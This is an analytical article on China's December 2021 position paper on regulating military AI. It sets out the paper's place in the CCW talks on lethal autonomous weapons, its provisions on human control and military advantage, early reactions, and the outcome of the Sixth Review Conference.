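# China's December 2021 position paper on regulating military applications of artificial intelligence

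## The weapons convention and China's position before December 2021

On 13 December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military uses of artificial intelligence to the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the roughly 900-word English text online the next day as *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The paper calls on states to keep weapons under human control, refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" and work out common rules through dialogue. It sets out the Chinese government's view and does not bind any state, including China.

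Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, called the paper his country's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). The claim holds only if military AI as a whole is treated as separate from autonomous weapons. China had put its views on autonomous weapons in writing five years earlier, and in 2018 it had told other governments that it wanted a treaty on them. How much the paper changed Chinese policy depends on those earlier positions and on the rules of the forum where China took them.

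### The convention and its rules

The CCW dates from 1981 and deals with weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describe it as an umbrella treaty, with the bans and restrictions contained in attached protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States join each one separately. In December 2016 the convention had 123 parties but the protocol on explosive remnants had only 91, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that join.

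China later chose the convention's protocol on blinding lasers as a model. The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons whose combat function, or one of them, is to blind people permanently. Because the ban depends on a weapon's purpose rather than its technology, armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, provided they take feasible precautions against blinding anyone. When the parties reviewed the protocol in 2016, they noted that there had been no confirmed use of such a weapon. This may be because the ban worked, or only because armies never had much use for blinding lasers. The protocol's drafters could all identify the weapon they were banning, an advantage that negotiators on autonomous weapons lack.

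About every five years the parties hold a Review Conference to examine how the convention is working and consider any amendments or new protocols. They hold ordinary meetings in the years between. At all of these meetings the parties decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes only if no party objects. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, observes that this rule allows individual great powers to block decisions. Its defenders can reply that a rule on new weapons achieves little if the states building them don't join it. Both points are right, and they explain why texts from this forum tend to be either vague or very late.

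### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

The term used under the convention is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. States have never agreed on an exact definition. A common working one comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that watches over the law of war. It defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.

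A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area while waiting for a target. Its crew loads a target profile, such as the radar signature of an air-defence battery, and launches it. The drone acts as an autonomous weapon if it detects a matching signal and attacks without anyone approving that strike, but not if it sends back a picture and a soldier presses a button to attack. The two cases can look the same to an outside observer. In March 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive maintains that the drone cannot attack unless an operator pushes the button, and Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, consider the matter difficult to verify.

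Military AI is a much wider field than autonomous weapons. It includes programs that sift images or intercepted messages for intelligence analysts, and decision-support software that proposes a course of action to a commander, who then gives the order. According to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018), the Chinese military was pursuing drone swarms, AI for electronic warfare and AI support for command decisions by 2018. Only some of that work falls under any definition of an autonomous weapon. As Bode and colleagues point out, an autonomous weapon also need not contain any AI, and air-defence systems have automated parts of their targeting for decades.

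International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already governs all of these weapons. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, must not attack where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions to spare them. The loitering munition may well recognise a radar, but it is harder to judge whether families live beside it and whether destroying it justifies the danger to them. Austria, Brazil and the Red Cross argue that such value judgements cannot be handed to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answer that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines could even improve compliance. Bruun, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, reports that the two sides still disagreed in 2021.

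### The expert group and its eleven principles

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the convention's parties asked their chairperson in 2013 to convene an informal meeting of experts on these weapons, and that three such meetings followed between 2014 and 2016. In its first decision, the Fifth Review Conference of December 2016 created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and named the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill as chair.

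All parties to the convention may take part in the group of governmental experts, as may observer states, international organisations and campaign groups, so it is more open than its name might suggest. The parties agree a mandate that sets what the group may do. The 2016 mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", which fell far short of negotiating a treaty. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the parties kept the wording broad on purpose, because three years of informal talks had left them with very different views of what the problem was.

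The group's main product is a list of eleven guiding principles. It agreed on ten "possible" principles in 2018, then dropped the word "possible" in 2019 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction. The parties adopted the list that November.

The principles did settle that humanitarian law applies fully to every weapon, including any autonomous one. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons throughout the system's life, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use, and should consider the risk that hackers interfere with it or terrorists obtain it. Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment. The principles also protect non-humanitarian interests. Any measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and the CCW "offers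 an appropriate framework" for the subject, which in practice favours keeping it in a forum where a single party can block any decision.

None of this binds anyone in law, and the states adopted it without prejudice to later discussions. What they left open was larger.

The states discussing autonomous weapons under the convention could not agree on a definition. Most accepted that autonomy is a matter of degree and that the functions that matter are selecting and attacking targets. India suggested treating the capacity to learn, or to redefine a mission, as a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru found that too restrictive. At a session in August 2019, the Russian delegation insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, arguing that many existing weapons already had it.

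Delegations also disagreed about how much control a human must have. Most spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement". At its insistence, the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report. The new eleventh principle refers instead to "human–machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages. This could include both approving a weapon's design and watching the weapon in flight.

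The group only listed the different positions on whether new law was needed. Its 2019 chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, set them out in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). Some states wanted a legally binding instrument, with a moratorium on development and use until it was ready. Others would have accepted a political declaration, a code of conduct or better national reviews of new weapons. Still others held that existing humanitarian law was enough.

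The parties then gave themselves two more years to develop a "normative and operational framework". Human Rights Watch (2019), which was campaigning for a ban, dismissed this goal as vague and far short of what was needed. The two years were to end with a report to the Sixth Review Conference. The group's last session closed on 8 December 2021 without agreed recommendations, five days before China submitted its paper.

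### What China had asked for since 2016

China set out its position on autonomous weapons at the same Review Conference that created the expert group. The Chinese government's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) opens with definitions, which China calls "the precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. China wanted states to settle what levels of autonomy there are, how autonomy differs from automation and remote control, and what part a human plays. It said a strict definition of the human role was necessary and that "such vague concepts as 'human judgement' or 'meaningful human control'" could not replace it. The later quarrel over those terms showed that the complaint was fair.

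China went further on the law than the eleven principles later would. It accepted that humanitarian law should in principle govern autonomous weapons, but it doubted that such a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, said that it could not judge proportionality, and thought that holding someone accountable for its use would be hard. China believed national reviews of new weapons could not solve these problems because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. It therefore supported a new binding protocol, like the one on blinding lasers, to deal with "issues related to the use of LAWS". Until there was a solution, it asked states to use such weapons with caution and above all to prevent their indiscriminate use against civilians.

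In its 2016 paper, China also made a case for the weapons, noting that they suit missions in places contaminated by nuclear, biological or chemical agents. It then warned that they would make war cheaper and so more frequent.

The two main requests work against each other under the consensus rule. If the parties must agree on a definition first, any of them, including China, can delay the protocol indefinitely by disputing the definition. A government that wanted a precise treaty might choose this order, but one that wanted a treaty quickly probably would not.

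In April 2018, in a new paper for the expert group, China completed its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon with a narrow list of five characteristics. One is that no one can stop the device once it has started. Kania, who compared the two papers, points out that a weapon with a working off switch would therefore fall outside the category, however independently it chose its targets. She also found that the new paper no longer included the explicit support for a binding protocol that China had given in 2016.

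On 13 April, the last day of the session, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Human Rights Watch (2018) welcomed the announcement in a statement to the meeting the same day. The announcement was more definite than the 2016 formula, since a protocol on "issues related to the use" of a weapon might only regulate it. But according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), when campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said it would cover only use, not development or production. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups seeking a treaty. The coalition put an asterisk beside China's name in its list of 26 countries in favour of a ban.

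The evidence that China supported a ban only on use comes mainly from the campaigners who asked the question, whom Kania quotes, but it is consistent with China's own 2016 text, which also covered only use. Bode and colleagues likewise describe China's support for a ban as "qualified", and emphasise the narrow definition.

A ban only on the use of autonomous weapons would still be a real restriction, and it has a precedent in the blinding-laser protocol, which forbids using or transferring the weapon but not developing or producing it. However, states could still design, test and stockpile autonomous weapons, so the ban would depend on their restraint in the middle of a war. China's definition is a bigger problem. It covers only weapons that cannot be stopped and that kill regardless of the target, and few armies would want those, so the ban could apply to almost nothing.

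China's motive for the offer is less clear. On the day of the announcement, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania suggests that China may have wanted to keep its own options open while putting pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. The offer also carried little risk, because France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States all rejected new law at the same session, and under the consensus rule their opposition ruled out a protocol. Yet Kania also doubts that the Chinese military would use fully autonomous weapons in battle, because it has a culture of centralized command and is reluctant to trust even its own officers with much discretion. On that reading, the offer would be sincere, since China was offering to give up something it did not want.

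China repeated its wish for a treaty in November 2019, though Human Rights Watch by then described China as "playing both sides of the issue". These statements all concerned weapons that attack on their own. Neither the 2016 paper nor the April 2018 call dealt with software that analyses intelligence or advises a commander. China turned to the wider field of military AI in December 2021.

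## What the paper asks of states

The paper has a short preamble and eight paragraphs, each on one subject. Most of the requests begin with "countries need to" or "countries should". In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English text, "must" appears only three times, all in the paragraph on technological security. None of these verbs creates a legal duty, but the choice among them shows where China was prepared to be firm.

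UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the paper only in English. Huanqiu's news report *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (2021) gives, in Chinese, the main points of the speech in which Li Song presented the paper. Some of these points are firmer than the English text.

### Military advantage and legitimate defence

On strategic security, China says "countries, especially major countries" need to develop and use military AI prudently, refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage", and prevent miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance.

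In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a Tsinghua University report on military AI and China-US relations, Zhu (2021) describes one way the balance could fail. AI makes it easier to find missile silos, which cheap and stealthy drones could then attack. A government might believe that it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces on the ground. Even if mistaken, this belief could start a war, because the government might take more risks in a crisis and the rival, fearing an attack, might feel that it had to strike first or lose.

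The paper's paragraph on military policy applies to all countries. It accepts that they will go on "developing advanced weapon systems and enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities", and asks them to bear in mind that military AI "shall never" serve as a means of starting a war or seeking hegemony. China also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territorial security. The UN Charter already forbids wars of aggression, so the treaty-like "shall never" adds no new ban on starting one. In Asia Times, Megha Pardhi of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, compares the sentence to a "no first use" pledge on nuclear weapons. This comparison is too generous, because a no-first-use pledge restrains a state even in a war it considers defensive, whereas China's sentence would let that state use its AI weapons first.

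In these two paragraphs, China asks states to build what they need for defence and to stop short of absolute advantage, but it doesn't say how to tell the two apart, how large an advantage has to be before it is absolute, or who decides. For example, a country that builds a network of satellites and drones to track mobile missile launchers will call it a warning system, but the country that owns the launchers will see preparations for a first strike.

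The word "absolute" also does not rule out ordinary superiority, which some Chinese officers openly wanted. Three days after China submitted the paper, *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, summarised it. The same issue described an article in the Chinese military's official newspaper that called "decision advantage" a key factor in winning future wars.

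Later Chinese texts did not supply the missing test. In its working paper on autonomous weapons, China (2022) asked states to "strike a balance between legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns". A 2025 submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, mentioned legitimate defence and absolute advantage in the same sentence and added that states should not harm the reasonable security interests of others. Applying that standard requires deciding which security interests are reasonable.

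The phrase makes more sense as a criticism of the United States than as a rule for states to follow. Li (2022), in *Statement by H.E. Amb. LI Song on Nuclear Disarmament*, accused Washington by name of "seeking absolute strategic advantage". Li could make that accusation without setting a threshold, but a defence ministry trying to follow the principle would need one to know which systems it should not buy.

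### Whose ethics

On law and ethics, China asks countries to uphold the "common values of humanity", put people's well-being first, follow the principle of "AI for good" and observe "national or regional ethical norms" when they develop, deploy and use weapons.

The Chinese for "AI for good" is 智能向善, roughly "intelligence directed towards good". CGTN, the state broadcaster's English-language channel, translated it as "smart for good" in its report *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military*. The Chinese government later explained some of these terms. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) lists the common values as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom, and connects "AI for good" with obeying applicable international law and keeping the technology from terrorists and organised criminals. In the 2025 submission, China applied the principle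 to armed forces, saying that military AI should help to keep the peace, comply with humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties. These explanations give the slogan some content, though much of it is law that states already have to obey.

The "national or regional" norms are harder to reconcile with a universal standard such as people's well-being, because they can differ as much as the governments that write them. In September 2021 a Chinese government committee issued *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, a set of general ethical norms for AI with six basic requirements, among them human well-being, privacy and controllability. NATO's defence ministers adopted an AI strategy that October, and a Pentagon unit published guidelines on responsible AI in November. Zhu suggests that China and the United States compare their documents in official talks, which implies that the two countries don't yet agree.

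China does not say whether "AI for good" overrides a national norm. If one country's norms allow a machine to pick out human targets and another's do not, each can follow its own and say that it has done what the paper asks. The wording was deliberate, since China repeated it when describing the paper in its 2022 position paper on AI ethics. China may have wanted to avoid accepting ethical standards written elsewhere.

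China says countries "need to ensure" that new weapons and the ways they use them comply with humanitarian law and other applicable international law, whatever their ethical norms permit. It asks them only to "strive" to reduce casualties and damage. It also asks them to prevent misuse and malicious use of the weapons, along with the indiscriminate effects "caused by such behaviours". This wording attributes the danger to the people using the weapons. In 2016 China had also attributed it to the weapons themselves, because it doubted that an autonomous system could tell soldiers from civilians at all.

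### Human control

The firmest sentence in the paper comes under technological security. Under it, relevant weapon systems "must" stay under human control, but states need only make "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend them at any time.

A crew might choose a loitering munition's search area and type of target before launching it, and keep a radio link so that it can call off the attack. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can stop the drone. The state has still met both requirements if control means setting limits before launch, because the crew set those limits and the drone's makers made an effort to keep it stoppable.

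There are practical reasons for asking only for efforts. No army can guarantee a radio link in battle, and a missile one second from impact cannot be recalled. Some Chinese military authors also wanted drones at sea to be able "to act independently should they lose contact with other forces", according to CNA's description of an article on a Chinese military website. The article was not official doctrine, but a strict rule that weapons must be stoppable at any time would have prohibited its proposal.

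In 2018 China wanted to ban only weapons that nobody could stop. The 2021 wording allows such a weapon if someone tried to make it stoppable, but the paper's human-control requirement covers far more weapons than the 2018 definition did.

Li's Chinese phrasing is stronger than the English. According to Huanqiu, he said countries should ensure that AI weapons are "永远" (always, or forever) under human control. His summary of the paper did not mention suspension. Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) reports a Defence Ministry spokesman still insisting that all relevant weapon systems be under human control.

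None of these statements specifies how much human control is enough. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, find that states differ over the technical, operational and decision-making aspects of human control. An engineer can exercise a kind of control by limiting what a weapon can attack, and an officer can do so by approving each strike. China wanted a strict definition of the human role in 2016, but its 2021 paper uses "human control" without defining it.

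In the same paragraph, China asks countries to make AI more secure, reliable and manageable, and to get better at assessing and controlling its risks. They must guarantee the security of AI data and should restrict the military use of that data. Taken literally, this restriction would affect much ordinary military work. But as Pardhi points out in Asia Times, developers can train a model on civilian data and then put it to military use, and face detection used at a security checkpoint can also help kill an enemy leader. China does not say which data it means or at what point the restriction would apply.

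### Research, testing and risk

Under the heading of research and development, China says countries need to show more "self-restraint" and provide the "necessary" interaction between people and machines throughout a weapon's life, taking account of the weapon and the conditions in which it will be used. This closely follows the expert group's eleventh guiding principle. China adds that humans bear final responsibility and that countries need to train operators and set up ways of holding people to account. In its 2025 list of the paper's subjects, China called this one "研发操作" (development and operation), which may explain why it includes training.

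Li was more direct than the paper about restraint. "Countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems," he said, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The paper refers more broadly to restraint in "AI research and development activities", and neither he nor the paper identifies any kind of research that should stop.

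On risk management, China asks countries to strengthen regulation of military AI, in particular by applying "tiered and categorized regulation", meaning stricter rules for some kinds of system than for others. It also asks them to avoid premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences, to study the risks of AI, and to limit the spread of its military applications.

The paper calls for a tiered system but doesn't define the tiers. Zhu reports that Chinese and American experts had already proposed several schemes at a Tsinghua forum on 4 December 2021, nine days before China submitted the paper. He writes that such schemes by scholars generally prohibit machines that can evolve by themselves and attack people autonomously, as well as the use of AI in nuclear weapons. The paper could have put such systems in a top tier and left the details for later.

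China likewise asks for risk assessment without naming a testing procedure. Before an army fields software that recognises tanks, someone has to decide how often it may mistake a bus for a tank, and whether to test it in smoke, in snow and against an enemy trying to fool it. Without such a standard, the word "premature" has no meaning. The paper also doesn't mention the legal review of new weapons, although the guiding principles call for one. The omission fits China's 2016 view that national reviews were too uneven to solve the problem, but the paper offers no replacement.

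China had made a more specific institutional proposal in September 2020, which the paper does not repeat. In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言*, Li (2020) called for an authoritative international mechanism to review scientific developments and assess the military uses and risks of new technologies. Governments would then negotiate rules based on its findings. In its 2025 submission, China did call for a "风险评估测试体系", a system for assessing and testing risks.

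### Common rules and access to technology

On rule-making, China wants countries to hold policy dialogues, consult companies, researchers and social organisations, and work towards "a universal international regime" and norms that rest on broad consensus. The paper does not say whether this regime should be a treaty. Li's speech uses the Chinese word "机制", which usually means "mechanism" and may refer to no more than a regular meeting. The Foreign Ministry's translators used "mechanism" for the same idea in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on December 14, 2021*. The paper does not name an organisation to host the regime, and never mentions the weapons convention to which China was submitting it.

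In its paragraph on international cooperation, China asks developed countries to help developing ones govern AI. It also argues that, because AI has both civilian and military uses, countries need to oppose "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

*Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), an opinion article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, indicates that this is aimed at the United States. It accuses the US of drawing ideological lines, stretching the concept of national security and setting up technological barriers to hold back other countries. Li had used similar language in the 2020 speech, condemning "technological decoupling" and a "technological cold war" as bullying.

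Since 2019 American companies had needed a licence to export technology to SenseTime, China's largest AI company, which specialises in facial recognition. On 10 December 2021 the US Treasury also banned American investment in it, accusing the company of enabling human rights abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. CNA reports that SenseTime postponed its stock market listing on 13 December, the day China submitted the paper. China had surely drafted the text before then, but with restrictions of this kind in mind. In late 2022 the United States restricted China's access to high-performance chips and, according to Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve*, expressly justified this as necessary to constrain Chinese advances in defence AI.

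The paper's objection to export restrictions is hard to reconcile with its request to limit the spread of military AI. A chip used to train a medical model can also be used to train a targeting model, so a government that wants to slow the spread of targeting models may refuse to sell the chip. One possible solution, which Li had proposed in 2020, is nondiscriminatory export controls in which all countries take part and which keep dangerous technology from terrorists. Such controls might work against terrorist groups, but they don't help a government that considers another state's army the danger, as the United States did China's.

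### What China left out

The paper does not use the words "autonomous weapons", although China submitted it to a conference that was to consider five years of expert talks on them. The Foreign Ministry made the connection the next day, when Wang called AI "highly relevant" to the convention's discussions of lethal autonomous weapons. The paper defines neither AI nor its military applications, although China insisted in 2016 that definitions come first.

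China does not propose a ban on any weapon or use. It neither repeats nor withdraws its earlier support for a binding protocol, and the paper's "universal international regime" could be a treaty or something much looser. By contrast, the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons, *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的立场*, recommends legally binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and the use of any autonomous weapon against people.

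The paper does not discuss verification, the means by which states check that others keep their commitments. Verification would be difficult even with a treaty, because a software update can remove the need for a human to approve an attack without changing anything an inspector could see from outside. Although the paper expresses concern for "global strategic balance and stability", it does not mention nuclear weapons, where a mistake would do the most damage.

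### Early reactions

The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish". The technology news site objected that China never mentioned restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves, and hid the omission behind obscure language. The headline is accurate, but no position paper could have prevented China from building weapons. The article quotes the passage on ethics, which is the vaguest in the paper, and leaves out the one on human control, which would restrict such machines if a government took it seriously.

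In Asia Times, Pardhi argues that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible power and shape the debate early. She is skeptical of any Chinese talk of regulation because AI is central to the Chinese military's plans for future war. She also warns that AI is a range of technologies, many of them civilian, and that the caveats in the proposal "might in effect render it meaningless".

Her argument about image is persuasive, because China gained credit for a proposal without giving up any weapons. She is less convincing on China's deeper motives. She thinks Beijing probably feared that it could not catch up, but also suggests that it might have expected its forces to be ready by the time states agreed on rules. The paper is consistent with either explanation. She also takes the word "proliferation" as a sign that China regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction, but the 2019 guiding principles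 had already used the word for autonomous weapons.

The best reply to these critics is that China put a requirement of human control in writing, for all countries including itself, two years after the United States had resisted the phrase in the expert group. Other governments can quote the sentence back to Beijing. The paper also addresses all military AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a program that only recommends targets to a commander, but the paper's requests for risk assessment, trained operators and human responsibility would.

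The human-control requirement is narrower than the paper's other requests because it covers only "relevant weapon systems". An intelligence program that wrongly marks a house as a command post is arguably not a weapon system, and China asks only for looser safeguards on such software.

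## The Sixth Review Conference and what it did with the paper

The talks on autonomous weapons had already failed once that month when China presented its paper. Governments had expected the expert group to give the Review Conference agreed recommendations. The group had lost more than a year to the pandemic, partly because Russia blocked all work under the convention in pandemic conditions until April 2021, as Hertwig (2022) recounts in the German journal Vereinte Nationen. It then met for twenty days between August and December, more than in any earlier year.

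### Deadlock in the expert group

The group's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, gathered the delegations' proposals into one draft and kept revising it. Bruun reports growing support for a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Germany had suggested drawing the line between fully and partially autonomous weapons, but several delegations doubted that anyone could apply this distinction.

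Delegations came closest to agreeing to ban weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Such a ban would have changed little, because using those weapons is already illegal. Some states and campaigners also wanted to prohibit weapons that are inherently unpredictable or that people cannot meaningfully control, but the group did not settle the details.

Most delegations wanted the recommendations to require "human control". Canada, Israel, the United States and others opposed the term, which was enough to keep it out under the consensus rule. The wording could matter in practice because a commander exercises "judgement" by deciding to launch a drone, while "control" suggests that someone can still direct it or call it off after launch.

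The group also argued about whether targeting software might repeat social biases and so mistake civilians for fighters. Russia and the United States thought it too early to put that risk in the recommendations. Most delegations supported legal reviews of new weapons, but India objected that the chair's draft on them was too prescriptive about a national matter.

Pecsteen proposed that the conference issue a political declaration on the points already settled, then give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico did not want one that merely repeated the 2019 guiding principles. The United States was also wary of the word "instrument", which suggested a treaty. Russia rejected the plan and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate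 unchanged.

The chair, Pecsteen, appealed for "constructive ambiguity", wording that each side could read in its own way, but the delegations could not agree even on such wording. On 8 December the group adopted a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that it had reached no consensus on its conclusions, and made no recommendation about its own future. Pecsteen issued the substantive sections as a chairperson's summary, which carries less weight because no other government has to endorse it.

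### What China said at the conference

Li Song presented the paper five days later, on the first day of the conference. He was the third of 49 speakers in that day's general exchange of views, according to *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*, a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The session was not meant for debate, and the afternoon's recording log, in the United Nations' *6th Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2021), shows delegations speaking for about five minutes each, with only the president speaking in between.

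The South China Morning Post reported that Li warned AI could reshape warfare and set off humanitarian crises, and that he said rules were needed. Xinhua quoted him as saying that the paper "proposes solutions" for developing and using military AI. Neither outlet reported that he asked the conference to adopt any part of the paper or to open treaty negotiations.

Campaigners at the conference were mainly interested in whether those negotiations would begin. *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference* (Acheson, 2021), an editorial for the league's daily bulletin, covers the first two days. It describes a treaty petition with more than 17,000 signatures and the appeals of New Zealand, Mexico and Panama, but does not mention China's paper. Acheson wanted a treaty and so was not neutral, but the omission is understandable because the paper took no position on the decision the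 conference had to make.

After the opening speeches, the conference divided its work between two committees, and China spoke in both. It made its 15 December statement in Main Committee I, which did not deal with autonomous weapons (Acheson, 2021, *Bracketing human suffering and gender diversity*). That committee was drafting other parts of the final declaration, and its members were arguing about incendiary weapons, mines and cluster munitions. Russia objected to a sentence on the participation of women and men that it had proposed a few hours earlier.

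Main Committee II was responsible for the expert group's new mandate. Its first draft report was dated 14 December, and revisions followed on the 16th and 17th, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. The 16 December version contained the compromise that the committee's chair had reached after closed-door consultations, and it included no instruction to negotiate.

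Acheson (2021) reports in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that nearly every delegation that spoke regretted this but was willing to accept the text for the sake of agreement. Austria said that "the logic of something being better than nothing" was not very convincing on such an urgent issue. Palestine argued that delay was not neutral, because it gave developers time to continue before any rules existed. The United States replied that disappointment was not the same as failure, and that governments should recognise their differences and keep working.

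China spoke in Main Committee II that day. Its speech would be the best evidence of whether it wanted a negotiating mandate. Acheson quotes Austria, Palestine and the United States at some length but does not report what China said.

### Who blocked a negotiating mandate

Commentators on the conference all blame Russia, but they differ on which other countries were responsible. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing a majority from opening negotiations. Hertwig names only Russia and the United States, as does Klare (2022) in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In a later survey of the talks, Boulanin singles out Russia, India and Cuba, but for the failure of the expert group's report earlier in December.

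These accounts can all be right, because opposing a draft report is different from opposing a treaty. Human Rights Watch counts Cuba among forty countries that wanted new international law on autonomous weapons, yet Boulanin reports that Cuba resisted most of the draft meant to prepare for such law. Bruun lists Britain and Japan among ten states that warned, "in varying degrees", against regulating too early. Those warnings show that they opposed quick action, but are weaker evidence that they would have vetoed a mandate.

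None of these sources names China as a blocker. Human Rights Watch blames "a handful of others" that were investing heavily in military AI, a description that would fit China, but the same statement includes China among the forty countries, with the qualification "on use only". Bruun also lists China among the supporters of a legally binding instrument, and not among the states that warned against early regulation.

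There is little sign that China pressed for a treaty that week, either. On the last day, sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and South Africa, made a joint statement criticising the use of the veto, which they said states should invoke "responsibly and seldom". Boulanin reads the statement as a condemnation of Russia, though it did not name Russia. China did not join the statement, and Reaching Critical Will does not list China among the closing speakers.

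As in 2018, China gave up little by supporting a treaty, because other states were going to block one anyway. China also accepted the final mandate, which any party could have blocked, but that does not show it approved of the text, since Austria accepted the mandate too and plainly disliked it.

### Ten days for "possible measures"

The conference closed on 17 December after agreeing that the expert group would continue. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces the mandate. The group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and other options related to the "normative and operational framework" for lethal autonomous weapons. It could take the convention's existing protocols as an example, and was to draw on legal, military and technological expertise. The text no longer contained Pecsteen's term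 "instrument". Boulanin concludes that the mandate mainly continued the previous one with minor adjustments, and that diplomats had settled most of it in private beforehand.

The wording still left some room for supporters of a treaty, since to "elaborate" a measure can mean to draft it, and the existing protocols are treaties. Eleven states, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, used that room in 2022 to submit a complete "Draft Protocol VI", but the mandate did not oblige anyone to negotiate over it.

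The conference allowed ten days of meetings in 2022, half as many as in 2021, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* called the result "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

Delegations struggled to use even the ten days they had. The first week began on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia wanted to postpone the session, complaining that sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days, delegations were still arguing about whether and how to proceed, so the new chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, turned the rest of the session into an informal meeting, which at least let them discuss one another's proposals.

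At the second session, in July, the group discussed the proposals in plenary on the first two days, then spent the rest of the week on its report. By then states had submitted ten working papers, one of them from China. Russia, with some support from Cuba and India, took up much of the time raising points of procedure. The group removed most of the substance from its draft report and recommended that states "intensify" their consideration of the proposals.

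At the close of the Review Conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to consider a treaty process outside the convention. Klare notes that one possibility was the UN General Assembly, where a majority can make a decision and no single state can veto it.

### Whether the paper influenced the outcome

The United Nations published the conference's official record, *Final document of the 6th Review Conference*, on 27 April 2022. Its last annex lists the conference's documents. The UN numbered China's paper second of four working papers, according to UNODA. The Red Cross and the Holy See submitted the papers on either side of it, and Russia used the fourth to announce that it was leaving the convention's Eastern European group. The numbering shows that China submitted the paper, but not that other delegations discussed or approved it.

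The UN disarmament office's online list dates China's paper 20 December, three days after the conference closed, but that is almost certainly when the UN posted or processed the file. The list gives the same date for the Red Cross and Holy See papers, and it dates Main Committee II's provisional programme 17 December, although the committee had started work on the 14th. China's Foreign Ministry had its own text online by the second day of the conference, so delegates could have read the paper before they settled the mandate, even if the UN had not yet issued it.

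The mandate contains very little that could have come from the paper. It covers only lethal autonomous weapons, not military AI in general, which was the main new element in China's proposal. It also has no requirement of human control, call for risk assessment or warning against seeking absolute military advantage.

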